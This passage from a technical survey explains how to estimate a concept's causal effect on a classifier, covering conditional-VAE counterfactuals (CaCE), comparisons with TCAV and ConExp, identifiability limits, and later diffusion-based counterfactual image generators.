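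The synthetic tasks are simple. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and they have no general method for telling which divergences are harmful. Even a smaller divergence can activate parts of the network that natural inputs do not use.

When the remedy is applied to concepts, the analyst must also name the confounders. In the car example, suppose the analyst wants to remove the car from a photograph that also shows a bicycle. The right target is the average activation of photographs with a bicycle and no car. That average is (1, −1), the true counterfactual, but only 5% of the photographs in the example are like this. If the analyst averages over all photographs without a car, the target becomes (−0.8, −1), and removing the car also removes most of the bicycle.

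### Turning an edited representation back into text

Instead of judging an edited activation by its distance from natural ones, we can try to find an actual text that corresponds to it. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) does this with an encoder, a model that turns a text s into a list of numbers enc(s). An edit f changes a concept such as gender in that list, and an inverter turns the result back into text:

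s′ = enc⁻¹(f(enc(s)))

The paper's reason for editing the representation is that texts often convey gender subtly, so changing names and pronouns may not be enough.

The inverter uses one language model to guess the text from the target encoding alone. The encoder then processes this guess, and a second language model writes a better version using the guess, its encoding, the target encoding and the difference between the two encodings. The inverter repeats this correction in further rounds.

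The inverter produces a text s′ even if no text encodes to exactly the edited representation, so s′ is only an approximate counterfactual. We can check the approximation by encoding s′ and measuring its distance from the edited representation. An advantage of inverting the edited representation, rather than feeding it directly to a classifier, is that the classifier then responds to an actual text, and a person can compare s and s′ to see what changed.

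The rewritten text may still differ from the original in more than the concept. If the edit also changed a correlated property, as LEACE changed the bicycle along with the car, a faithful inverter will reproduce that change in the text.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) edited language models themselves and found unwanted changes of this kind in the resulting text. A language model chooses each token partly at random, which can be described as adding random numbers to the tokens' scores and taking the highest total. The method infers random numbers that could have led to a given sentence, then reuses them with the edited model to generate the sentence it would have written instead. This procedure follows Pearl's three steps of abduction, action and prediction.

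In one experiment, the edit changed where the model located the Louvre. The researchers collected 75 sentences that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris, and generated a counterfactual for each. The new sentences were generally similar in meaning to the originals, but more than the museum's location had changed, including parts that were unrelated to the location, though possibly correlated with it. If a classifier scored the two versions differently, the researchers could not attribute the difference to the location alone.

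## Generating counterfactual images with a conditional variational autoencoder

An analyst can read an edited activation by turning it back into text, but the text also reflects anything else the edit changed. Goyal and colleagues change the input instead. They generate pairs of pictures that should differ only in the concept, run the classifier on both and subtract one score from the other. Every activation has a preimage, because the classifier computes it from an actual picture. The difficulty is generating pairs in which the concept changes and everything else stays the same.

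The function g that turns concepts and noise into a picture is unknown for ordinary photographs, so Goyal and colleagues train a neural network called a conditional variational autoencoder (conditional VAE) to approximate it.

### Training a conditional VAE

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent vector z, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from z. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent number, and the decoder receives a random draw

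z = μ + σ × ε

where ε comes from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A conditional VAE also supplies labels, such as "red", to both networks. Kingma, Rezende and colleagues (2014), in *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*, built an early model of this kind for datasets in which few images have labels. Goyal and colleagues cite a later one, by Sohn, Yan and Lee (2015), in *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models*.

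*VCNet* (2022) gives a compact form of the loss that training minimizes:

loss = −E[log p(x | z, c)] + KL[q(z | x, c) ‖ p(z)]

Here x is the image and c stands for its labels. The first term is small when the decoder, given z and the labels, assigns a high probability to the original image. In the second term, q is the distribution from which the encoder draws z, and p(z) is the standard normal distribution. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. For each latent number it equals

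½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, in which case the latent number z contains no information about the image. Storing information in z makes it larger, so training favours storing only information that improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the increase.

The loss penalizes storing information in the latent vector z, which discourages the encoder from recording what the label already provides. Suppose the encoder uses one latent number to record the colour of a bar, with a mean of 1 for red, a mean of −1 for green and a standard deviation of 0.5. This adds ½ × (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39) ≈ 0.82 to the loss for every image. If the decoder already takes the colour from the label, recording it in z doesn't improve the reconstruction. No label gives the bar's exact position, so z has to record it. *VCNet* offers the intuition that the latent vector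 need not represent the category and can instead focus on content that all categories share.

With handwritten digits, this shared content includes the handwriting style. When Kingma and colleagues kept the latent vector fixed and changed the digit label, the decoder produced different digits in the same style.

### Why changing a label imitates an intervention

The decoder has the same form as g, with its labels corresponding to the concepts and z to the noise. Changing one label while keeping z and the other labels fixed therefore changes the decoder's inputs in the same way that an intervention changes the inputs of g.

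The decoder can take any combination of labels as input, however rarely they occur together in the data. Suppose that 99% of the horizontal bars in a dataset are red and the other 1% are green. Selecting the green images would give mostly vertical bars, but the decoder can still generate an image from the labels "green" and "horizontal". It may draw this combination poorly, because a training set of 10,000 images, half of them horizontal bars, would include only 50 green horizontal bars.

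The imitation also requires a model in which z and the labels are independent, like the one by Kingma and colleagues. Sohn and colleagues let the distribution of z depend on the condition, but note that this dependence is easy to drop. De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, explain why it must be dropped if z represents background noise. If the distribution of z depended on the label, z would partly be a consequence of the concept, and an intervention on the concept would have to change z as well.

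Independence from z is not enough if the concept is correlated with something that has no label. In the invented street photographs, 90% of the images with a car and 10% of those without one contain a bicycle. If a conditional VAE receives only the label for cars and learns to reproduce the photographs perfectly, its decoder must draw a bicycle for 90% of latent vectors when the label is "car" and for 10% when it is "no car". Changing the label therefore adds or removes a bicycle for at least 80% of latent vectors. The average difference in the bicycle score is 0.72, the same as ConExp, although cars have no effect on the classifier.

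A second label, for bicycles, solves this particular problem because the decoder can then draw a street with a bicycle and no car. Goyal and colleagues always give their model the label of the class that the classifier predicts, along with the concept. They say they do this to measure the effect within a class and to improve the generator. Including the class label also keeps the class fixed when the concept changes, which removes the most obvious source of confounding.

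### The model and its two estimators

In the final version of the paper, the latent vector has both discrete and continuous parts, a design from *Direct Optimization through arg max for Discrete Variational Auto-Encoder* (Lorberbom, Gane and colleagues, 2018). A discrete latent variable takes one of a few values, such as glasses or no glasses, while a continuous one describes a feature that varies by degrees. In Lorberbom and colleagues' mixed model, the image passes through shared layers, whose output goes to one encoder for the discrete part and another for the continuous part.

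An encoder is harder to train when its variables are discrete. It gives each option a score, adds random noise and picks the option with the highest total. A tiny change in the encoder's weights usually doesn't change which option it picks, so the gradient is usually zero. Lorberbom and colleagues pick an option twice, once as usual and once after adding a small multiple of the decoder's score for each option to its total. They use the difference between the two picks to adjust the encoder.

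Their method can also use labels to tie the discrete part to attributes that people recognize. With labels for 100 of 50,000 training images of handwritten digits, the discrete part identified the digit correctly 95.4% of the time. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, they trained a model with eight attributes and generated faces with glasses, a smile or a different gender while keeping the continuous part fixed.

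Goyal and colleagues estimate the effect of a concept in two ways. Dec-CaCE uses only the decoder:

1. Draw a random latent vector z and choose a class label.
2. Decode z with that class label and the concept set to 1.
3. Decode the same z with the same class label and the concept set to 0.
4. Run the classifier on both pictures and subtract the second score from the first.
5. Repeat this for many latent vectors and average the differences.

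EncDec-CaCE starts from a real image:

1. Encode the image together with its class and concept labels, and draw z from the resulting distribution.
2. Decode z with the same class label and the opposite concept label.
3. Run the classifier on the original image and on the generated one.
4. Subtract the score without the concept from the score with it.
5. Average the differences over all the images of interest.

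The steps of EncDec-CaCE correspond to Pearl's abduction, action and prediction. Encoding infers the background conditions of one image, changing the label is the action, and decoding computes the consequence. EncDec-CaCE can therefore estimate the effect for a single image, or for a chosen set such as the images the classifier gets wrong. Dec-CaCE does not start from a particular image, so it gives only an average effect.

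Dec-CaCE compares the classifier's scores on two generated images, while EncDec-CaCE compares its scores on a generated image and a real one. VAEs tend to produce blurred images, and if the classifier responds to the blur, EncDec-CaCE includes that response in its estimate of the concept's effect. An analyst could avoid this by comparing the counterfactual with a reconstruction of the original image under its original labels.

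For an ideal decoder, we can work out exactly what Dec-CaCE measures. Suppose that random draws of z reproduce the true distribution of images for every combination of class l and concept C. Averaging over z then gives the average score for that combination, so

Dec-CaCE = Σₗ P(l) × (E[f(I) | C = 1, l] − E[f(I) | C = 0, l])

This is the adjustment formula, adjusting only for the class. An analyst could compute the same sum from real images, without a generator, if every combination of concept and class occurred often enough. Goyal and colleagues present both estimators as approximations to this formula. They expect the estimators to work only to the extent that the VAE captures how the images are generated, and only if the labels include every important confounder.

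### Bars whose colour nearly matches their direction

The paper's motivating case uses BARS, a set of images of red and green bars, and a classifier that predicts whether a bar is horizontal or vertical. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones are red. Goyal and colleagues switched the colour of each bar and recorded how the classifier's score changed. With enough training data, the classifier learned to ignore colour, so the true causal concept effect (CaCE) of colour was 0.

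A perfect classifier would have a ConExp of about 0.8 on these images, because 90% of the red bars and 10% of the green ones are horizontal. TCAV, which measures how often a small step along a concept direction raises the score, was 1.0 for colour, the highest possible value.

In the main experiment on BARS, Goyal and colleagues varied the proportions to obtain classifiers that use colour to different degrees. They trained a small network with three layers for each mix. The table gives the effect of colour on the score for "horizontal":

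| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True CaCE | ConExp | TCAV | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% / 1% | 0.585 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.592 | 0.304 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.476 | 0.987 | 0.967 | 0.491 | 0.262 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.395 | 0.699 | 0.968 | 0.444 | 0.041 |

When the proportions were 60% and 40%, the true effect was 0 and neither estimate exceeded 0.021, while ConExp was 0.213. So the classifiers used colour only when it was an extremely reliable clue for at least one of the directions, and even at 99/1 colour did not fully determine the prediction.

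Dec-CaCE's estimates were within 0.05 of the true effect in every case. EncDec-CaCE's estimates were about half of the true effect at 99/1 and 98/2, and about a tenth of it at 99/50, where it was less accurate than ConExp, which does not attempt causal inference. An analyst who relied on EncDec-CaCE would have concluded that the network hardly uses colour, even though repainting the bars changes the network's score by 0.4 on average.

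BARS is also close to an ideal case for the method, because colour and direction are the only properties that matter and the decoder receives labels for both. The results show that a conditional VAE can learn to generate rare combinations well enough to measure an effect, but they don't cover cases where a confounder has no label.

### Digits, rooms and faces

The other three experiments use more varied pictures. Coloured MNIST consists of handwritten digits in different colours, with the digit as the class and the colour as the concept. A program can recolour a digit without changing its shape, so the true effect is again known. Coloured MNIST is harder for the generator than BARS because the generator has to preserve the strokes of a particular handwritten digit while changing their colour.

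COCO-Miniplaces consists of scenes from Miniplaces, some with an object cut from a COCO photograph pasted on. The scene is the class and the presence of the object is the concept. To find the true effect, the researchers run the classifier on the same scene with and without the object. In the final version of the paper, the true effect was 0.694 when the object appeared in 99% of one class and 1% of the other. The Dec-CaCE estimate was 0.651, and the EncDec-CaCE estimate was 0.345.

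These backgrounds are real photographs, so the result for Dec-CaCE is more impressive than on BARS. But the true effect here is the effect of pasting an object into the image, which can differ from the effect of a real object in the room. A generator trained on ordinary photographs would have to learn how an object changes the rest of a scene without paired photographs of the same room with and without it.

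CelebA consists of ordinary photographs, so no program can produce the true counterfactual of a face. Goyal and colleagues used StarGAN as a reference, another generative model that changes attributes such as hair colour in a photograph of a face. The experiment therefore measures how closely two generators agree, and we can't treat the reference as the truth the way we can on BARS.

Agreement between the two generators is weaker evidence than it would be if they were likely to make different mistakes, because both learn from photographs in which the same attributes occur together. *Adversarial Information Factorization* (Creswell, Mohamied and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from another generative model, in which making a woman's hair blonde also changed her make-up. Suppose a classifier responds to make-up and ignores hair. If both generators add make-up when they make hair blonde,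 both will produce an apparent effect of blonde hair that does not exist.

### Why starting from a real image may lower the estimate

Dec-CaCE was much more accurate than EncDec-CaCE on BARS and in the final COCO-Miniplaces experiment, even though the way the decoder is trained seems to favor EncDec-CaCE. During training, the decoder receives latent vectors that the encoder computed from real images. EncDec-CaCE also uses such vectors, while Dec-CaCE uses random draws, which may differ from the vectors the decoder was trained on. Sohn and colleagues discuss this mismatch as a weakness of conditional VAEs.

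The most likely explanation is that the latent vector z of a real image still contains the concept. This is an inference from work on similar models, since the cause cannot be determined from the CaCE results alone. If z encodes a red bar but the label is "green", the decoder receives a contradictory input unlike any in its training, and it may draw a red bar anyway. The original and the supposed counterfactual then get nearly the same score. At 99/1 on BARS, for example, EncDec-CaCE would be about half the true effect if half of the bars kept their colour. Counting how many generated bars changed colour would be a way to check this.

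Creswell and colleagues did such a count for smiles, using photographs of smiling people and a conditional VAE with an additional network that pushes it to produce realistic pictures. When they changed the label to "not smiling", a separate classifier labeled only 22% of the new faces as not smiling. They then trained another network to predict the smile from z, and trained the encoder to make that network fail. *CausaLM* uses the same kind of adversarial training to remove information about adjectives from BERT. This training raised the success rate for smiles to 98%, and the reconstructions stayed as accurate as before.

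They distinguish between generating a new face with a chosen attribute and changing that attribute in a given face, a distinction that closely fits the two CaCE estimators. A model that can do the first may still be unable to do the second. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues report the same problem. When z came from a real image, changing the label could have no effect on their decoder's output, even if the output matched the labels for random z.

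They measured the problem on brain scans by changing the recorded sex, generating a new scan, and having a classifier identify the intended sex from it. The classifier scored about 0.82 after ordinary training, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.99 after further training with a penalty for counterfactuals that did not match their new labels.

However, this explanation works only if the latent vectors of real images indicate the colour more clearly than random vectors do. If every latent vector clearly encoded a colour, a random one would contradict the label about half the time, and Dec-CaCE should be inaccurate too. Such a difference is plausible, because the KL term brings the two distributions closer together without making them identical, but nobody has shown that it occurred on BARS.

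The problem does not always occur. On a set of handwritten digits, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues changed the digit label, and their model drew the requested digit 99.5% of the time when z came from a real image and 98.5% of the time when z was random. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) likewise presents the extra training step as a remedy for a problem seen on some datasets. An analyst who uses EncDec-CaCE should therefore check, for each model and concept, that the generated images show the new value.

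### Comparing CaCE with TCAV

Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV greatly exaggerates the importance of correlated concepts, but part of this conclusion depends on comparing numbers with different meanings. CaCE measures the size of the change in score, whereas TCAV counts only its direction, so a concept that raises every score by a tiny amount gets a TCAV value of 1.0.

A TCAV score of 1.000 may correctly indicate that adding red would raise the score for "horizontal" in every image. It does not overestimate the true effect of 0.585 by 0.415, because TCAV and CaCE are on different scales. ConExp is on the same scale as CaCE, so its errors on BARS are errors in the size of the effect.

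The case with 90% and 10% is more damaging, because TCAV gave colour the highest possible score even though colour had no effect. TCAV is also poor at separating strong effects from weak ones. In the first version of the paper, it gave a score of 1.000 to pasted objects with true effects of 0.226 and 0.611.

Goyal and colleagues attribute the failure on BARS to the correlation between colour and direction, since they found that TCAV correctly dismissed colour when the two were independent. However, the false alarms that Schrouff and colleagues found on BARS occurred when colour and direction were independent. Correlation may have contributed to the score of 1.0, but counting signs can produce such a score without it.

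### Two diagnostic tests

On real photographs the true effect is unknown, so Goyal and colleagues propose two checks that do not require it. The first estimates the effect of the class label on the classifier's own score for that class. If the classifier is accurate, changing the label from "bathroom" to "shower" should change its output a lot. A small estimate would suggest that the generator doesn't depict the classes properly.

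The other check uses a dummy concept. Each image gets a random label of 0 or 1, and the VAE trains with this label as if it were a concept. The label's estimated effect should be close to 0.

The estimated effect of the class label was 0.152, which is 76% of the maximum possible value of 0.2, and the estimated effect of the dummy concept was 0.003. The model therefore passed the test, though not perfectly. The maximum would be 0.2 if the absolute changes were averaged over ten classes, because a perfect switch from one class to another changes two of the ten probabilities by 1 and leaves the other eight at 0.

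Goyal and colleagues say that failing a test suggests that an estimate is seriously wrong, but passing does not show that it is correct. ConExp, for example, passes both tests, even though it gave 1.000 on BARS when the true value was 0.585. It passes the first because the average score for a class is much higher among images of that class than among others, and the second because the average score is almost the same for both values of a random label.

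The dummy concept is an easy test because it is independent of everything else in the image. A decoder that ignored all concept labels would also pass it. A harder test would use a concept that is strongly correlated with the class but has no effect, like the colour of the bars in the motivating case. But the researchers need the true counterfactuals to know that such a concept has no effect, and they don't have them for ordinary photographs.

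### Generating activations instead of pixels

The first version of the paper also describes a method that falls between generating images and editing activations. Realistic photographs are hard to generate because they have so many pixels, so Goyal and colleagues trained a second conditional VAE on activations from an intermediate layer of the classifier. Its encoder takes an activation with its class and concept labels, and its decoder produces a new activation. The remaining layers of the classifier then compute a score from the new activation. Both estimators work as before.

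This greatly reduces what the generator has to learn. A common input for ResNet-50, the classifier in their experiment on scenes, has 150,528 numbers, while the last layer before the scores has only 2,048. However, the analyst needs access to the classifier's internals, whereas the pixel version works with any classifier that accepts images.

To test both versions, Goyal and colleagues pasted one object, always the same size and in the same place, onto pictures of bathrooms and showers. They had first tried random pairs of scenes, but these were usually so different that the classifier did not use the object, and the true effect was always 0. The classifier confused bathrooms and showers more than any other pair, so using the object could help it tell them apart.

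The table gives the effect of the object on the score for "bathroom":

| Object in bathrooms / showers | True CaCE | Dec, pixels | EncDec, pixels | Dec, activations | EncDec, activations | ConExp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.150 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.489 | 0.484 | 0.546 | 0.437 | 0.343 | 0.639 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.584 | 0.520 | 0.557 | 0.498 | 0.376 | 0.711 |
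| 99% / 1% | 0.611 | 0.542 | 0.566 | 0.514 | 0.423 | 0.741 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.226 | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.152 | 0.082 | 0.365 |

With generated activations, Dec-CaCE was closer to the truth than ConExp in every row. EncDec-CaCE had a larger error than ConExp in three of the five rows, although in the opposite direction.

With pixels, EncDec-CaCE did well in this version and beat Dec-CaCE in three rows. At 99/1, its estimate was 93% of the true effect, compared with 50% in the final version of the paper. The estimator is the same in both versions, so its accuracy must depend heavily on the particular generator, classifier and images.

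Generated activations can be more realistic than erased ones. In the two-number example, where the activation is (K, C) for bicycles and cars, flipping the car along LEACE's direction turned (1, 1) into (−0.6, −1), which no photograph produces. A well-trained VAE with labels for both concepts would produce (1, −1), the activation of a street with a bicycle and no car. A VAE can also learn curved or otherwise irregular patterns in the activations, whereas LEACE only corrects averages.

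Confounding can remain even when the activations are realistic. If the VAE received only the label for cars, it would still always produce one of the four natural activations, but for most latent vectors the bicycle would change along with the car, as it does with generated pictures.

A generated activation may also have no preimage, meaning no image that produces it, because the decoder only approximates the activations of real images. A person can see whether a car remains in a generated picture but not in a list of 2,048 numbers, so an analyst would have to train another classifier to check the activation, as Canby and colleagues did for edited activations.

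## When a generated counterfactual can stand for an intervention

A generated picture can show a street without a car and still differ from how the original street would have looked without its car. The training data contain no pairs of photographs showing the same street with and without a car. Instead, the generator is trained to make its pictures for the label "no car" resemble the photographs with that label. It therefore learns p(image | concept), the distribution among images that happen to have the concept, whereas a causal effect requires p(image | do(concept)).

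In the two-number example, K records bicycles, C records cars and the score is 2K. If a generator reproduces the photographs perfectly but its only label is C, changing that label usually changes the bicycle too, and the car appears to have an effect of 3.2, the same as ConExp. If the generator receives both labels and the analyst changes C while keeping K fixed, the pictures differ only in the car, and the effect is 0.

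Both generators match their training data perfectly, so more photographs or a larger network would not make their answers agree. Which answer is better depends on what the numbers describe. If they describe light sensitivity and headache, the total effect is 3.2, not 0. An analyst who chooses which labels to hold fixed is making a causal assumption about which concepts are confounders and which are consequences.

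### Generators that reproduce confounding

*A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (Chen, Ruan and Zhang, 2026) measures this problem on data where the right answer is known. Each image in the first dataset shows a handwritten 0 or 1 on a green or blue background. A hidden variable U equals 1 for 40% of the images, and the background is blue whenever the digit differs from U. The digit is a 1 in 70% of images with U = 0 but only 30% of those with U = 1.

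If someone sets the digit to 1, the background is blue whenever U = 0, which is 60% of the time. Among the images that already show a 1, U = 0 is more common, so the share of blue backgrounds is higher:

(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.78

The second dataset consists of celebrity faces. Chen and colleagues resampled them so that a hidden attribute influenced both whether a face was young and whether it had heavy make-up. The table gives the share of images with a blue background or heavy make-up.

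| Images | Under intervention | In the training data | VAE | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0, blue | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Digit 1, blue | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Not young, make-up | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Young, make-up | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Both generators stayed close to the training data. For a classifier that detects make-up perfectly, the effect of youth in this constructed dataset is 0.46 − 0.33 = 0.13. The diffusion model's pictures would give 0.35 − 0.51 = −0.16, which has the wrong sign. With the digits, the diffusion model produces too many blue backgrounds for both digits, and the two errors nearly cancel in the subtraction, giving a difference of 0.19 when the true difference is 0.20. A single accurate estimate is therefore weak evidence that a generator has dealt with confounding.

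An analyst can bound the effect without any information about U, using a method that Charles Manski published in 1990. In the digit data, 54% of the images show a 1, and 42% show a 1 on blue. The other 46% show a 0, and anywhere from none to all of them might have had a blue background with a 1. If an intervention set every digit to 1, the share of images with a blue background would therefore be between 0.42 and 0.42 + 0.46 = 0.88. The same reasoning for the digit 0 gives 0.28 to 0.82, so the effect is between 0.42 − 0.82 = −0.40 and 0.88 − 0.28 = 0.60. This range is always 1 wide and always includes zero, so determining even the sign of the effect requires a further assumption.

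Chen and colleagues respond by training a family of generators that all fit the data about equally well but imply different interventions. The reported estimates lie within Manski's limits but may not include the true effect. For the faces, the four settings in the main comparison imply effects of youth between −0.06 and 0.02, while the true effect is 0.13. Chen and colleagues say their method does not guarantee full coverage.

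### What images and labels cannot identify

A quantity is identifiable if every causal model that fits the data and the stated assumptions gives it the same value. In *Counterfactual Image Editing*, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) prove that the joint distribution of an image and its counterfactual is almost never identifiable from images and labels alone. It remains unidentifiable even if the analyst also knows the correct causal diagram, which shows what causes what but not the equations.

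One of their examples concerns portraits in which 20% of the young people and 40% of the old people have grey hair. How likely is it that a young man without grey hair would have it if he were old? Three causal models produce exactly the same portraits but give different answers:

- Age does not affect hair, and a hidden cause makes old age and grey hair occur together. The answer is 0.
- Age affects hair, and a person's hair colour in youth is unrelated to what it would be in old age. The answer is 40%.
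- Age affects hair, and everyone who is grey when young would also be grey when old. Those people make up half of the 40%. The other half must come from the 80% who are not grey when young, so the answer is 0.2 / 0.8 = 25%.

A causal diagram with an arrow from age to hair and no hidden common cause rules out the first model but fits both others. With this diagram, the two percentages allow any answer from 25% to 50%. An extra assumption, such as that nobody loses grey hair by ageing, would narrow the answer to 25%.

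However, the models that give 40% and 25% also give the same average effect. In both, making everyone old instead of young raises the share of people with grey hair by 20 percentage points, so the CaCE of age is 0.2 for a classifier that detects grey hair. Only the effects on particular people, or on a group such as young men without grey hair, remain undetermined. The second theorem is therefore a more serious obstacle to explaining one prediction than to estimating an average effect, for which a diagram without hidden confounding can be enough.

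Features without labels cause a similar problem. Suppose half of the people smile at every age. One generator leaves the smile alone when it changes a person's age, while another reverses it every time. Both produce the right share of smiles at every age, so no collection of portraits can show which is correct. For a classifier that detects smiles, the average effect of age is 0 with either generator, but with the second, the classifier's output changes by +1 or −1 for every portrait.

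Pan and Bareinboim propose a weaker goal. The analyst lists the features that matter. The generator has to fit the data and keep its counterfactual probabilities for those features within the limits set by the data and the diagram. For example, if age does not affect gender in the diagram, making a woman older must never turn her into a man. Features not on the list, such as the smile, can change in any way.

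### Composition, reversibility and effectiveness

In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) derive three checks from properties of counterfactuals that hold in every causal model. The checks do not require the true counterfactual.

Composition means that setting a concept to the value it already has changes nothing. If the analyst asks for a car in a photograph that already has one, the generator should return the same photograph. Reversibility means that undoing an edit restores the original, so removing the car and putting it back should return the original photograph. Effectiveness means that the concept takes the value the analyst asked for. If the analyst removes the car, a separate classifier should detect no car in the result.

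No single check is enough. Monteiro and colleagues tested two deliberately poor methods on coloured handwritten digits. The first returns every image unchanged, so it has perfect composition and reversibility, but it produces the requested digit only 10.5% of the time. The second, a VAE without its encoder, draws a random image with the requested labels. It produces the right digit 97.1% of the time, but its composition error, the average distance from the original image, is 19.0. With the encoder, the error is 6.0 after one edit that should change nothing and 17.4 after ten, which is almost as far from the original as a random image.

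Improving the result on one check can also worsen it on another. Monteiro and colleagues edited whether people smiled in photographs of celebrities, using a model with 42 groups of latent variables. When they inferred all 42 from the original photograph, the composition error was 3.7 and the effectiveness score was 0.85 out of 1. When they inferred only 8, effectiveness rose to 0.93, but the composition error rose to 20.9. Inferring all 42 risks underestimating the effect of a smile because some faces keep their old expression. If only 8 are inferred, a classifier may respond to the other changes in the image.

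A reversibility test can penalize a correct generator. Removing a red car or a blue car from the same street may produce identical images, so a second edit that puts the car back has no way to recover its colour. Monteiro and colleagues note that it is usually hard to tell whether the real process behind an image is reversible.

An edit's measured effectiveness depends on the classifier used to evaluate it. When Monteiro and colleagues trained their classifiers on digits whose colour was correlated with their shape, accuracy on digits fell from 99.2% to 90.7%. Resampling the training images to break the correlation raised it to 96.7%. The biased classifiers still ranked the generators in nearly the same order, so they were more reliable for comparing generators than for measuring how often an edit works.

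With good judges, the check can detect confounding between labelled concepts. After one VAE changed the digit, the colour was off by 1.3 percentage points of the colour scale when colour and digit were independent in the training data, and by 10.7 points when they were correlated. Resampling reduced the larger error only to 6.4 points, because some combinations of digit and colour were missing from the data. In another version, 1% of the images had a random colour, and resampling reduced the average error from 8.5 to 2.3 points, although the results without resampling varied widely between runs.

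A generator can pass all three checks despite an unlabelled confounder. Suppose a generator with only the label for cars draws a bicycle in a certain street whenever it draws a car, and its encoder always recovers the correct latent vector. Asking for the car that is already there returns the same picture. Removing the car works but also removes the bicycle, and restoring the car brings both back. The generator passes every check, yet it gives an effect of 3.2 when the true effect is 0. The generator that reverses smiles also passes.

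This happens because the three properties hold in every causal model, including one in which cars cause bicycles. Passing the checks shows that the edits could be the counterfactuals of some causal model, but not that this model produced the photographs.

### Image generators after CaCE

Later generators produce much sharper images than the conditional VAE of Goyal and colleagues, but most work on them evaluates the images rather than the effect of a concept on a classifier.

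In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) aim to preserve more of the original image. A diffusion model learns to turn pure noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. In a version without randomness, the steps can also run in reverse, from a photograph to the noise that would produce it. Rasal and colleagues use this reverse run, with the photograph's own labels, as Pearl's abduction step, then run the model forwards with the new labels.

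The recovered noise mostly records low-level structure and does not preserve features such as a person's identity. Semantic abduction therefore adds an encoder that summarizes the photograph in a vector, which stays fixed while the model removes the noise. Dynamic abduction infers a new summary at each step to better preserve backgrounds and individual details.

These changes make it less likely that a classifier responds to blur or to a different face. They do not address hidden confounding, which the framework excludes by assuming that the background causes of different variables are independent. Rasal and colleagues evaluate their images with the three checks and a measure of perceptual similarity, but they do not estimate a classifier's concept effects.

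*Causal-Adapter* aims to make a generator follow a causal graph that the analyst supplies. *Causal-Adapter* (2026) leaves a large text-to-image model unchanged and trains a smaller network beside it to feed in attributes such as age and gender. Each attribute with causes in the graph has its own equation:

attribute = function of its causes + noise

When the analyst changes a person's age, the equations first update attributes that depend on it, such as baldness, and the model then generates the new face. Running a classifier on these pictures would therefore give the total effect of age.

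The paper reports up to 91% less error in the requested attributes than earlier methods on Pendulum, a synthetic dataset. On brain scans, it reports that the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, fell by up to 87%. Both figures are best cases, and neither measures a concept's effect on a classifier. They also cannot show whether the graph is right, and a generator that faithfully follows a wrong graph will give a wrong estimate of the effect.

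Diffusion models often use guidance to make the new labels take hold. *Causal-Adapter* offers it as an option, in which the noise estimate for each step becomes

α × (estimate with the labels) + (1 − α) × (estimate without them)

With α = 3, this is three times the first estimate minus twice the second, which exaggerates the labels' contribution. Guidance can therefore improve effectiveness while distorting the size of an effect. For example, if guidance produces an unusually broad smile, a classifier may respond more strongly than it would to an ordinary smile.

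UnCoVAEr is the only one of these later image methods evaluated on its estimates of concept effects. *Identifiable Estimation of Causal Concept Effects under Visual Latent Confounding* introduces it for confounders that are visible in the image but unlabelled, such as bicycles in photographs where only cars are labelled. Guided by the labelled concepts and the outcome, the model learns a representation of the unlabelled factors and then adjusts for it. The paper proves that this representation is sufficient for adjustment under standard assumptions. On handwritten digits and celebrity faces, UnCoVAEr's estimates were less biased than those of several other kinds of method.

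This is compatible with the negative results of Pan and Bareinboim, because UnCoVAEr relies on additional assumptions and does not need to recover each image's counterfactual. In the street example, a representation that captured K would lower the estimate from 3.2 to 0. The analyst still has to know that the bicycle is a confounder and not a mediator.

In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) instead look for the smallest change to an image that would reverse the model's prediction. Earlier diffusion methods often need a separate classifier that works on noisy images. Oueslati and colleagues build the classifier into the generator through a concept bottleneck, a layer that represents the image using named concepts. Users can switch these concepts on or off, and a mask confines the changes to the relevant parts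 of the image.

On benchmarks including celebrity faces, their method reversed predictions at least as often as earlier methods and stayed closer to the original images. But the rate of reversals does not measure the effect of a concept. If removing a person's glasses lowers a probability from 0.95 to 0.60, the effect is 0.35 but the prediction stays the same. A drop from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses the prediction, although the effect is only 0.02. The method is also designed to preserve correlations between features. This helps keep images plausible, but if removing a car also removed a bicycle, it would distort the estimate of the car's direct effect.

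### Rewriting a text twice

A language model can edit a text while leaving most of it unchanged, so the analyst does not need a label for every confounder. The main difficulty is that the model also makes unrequested changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson et al., 2025) corrects for these side effects in a study of reward models, which score responses to a prompt and help developers train language models to give better answers.

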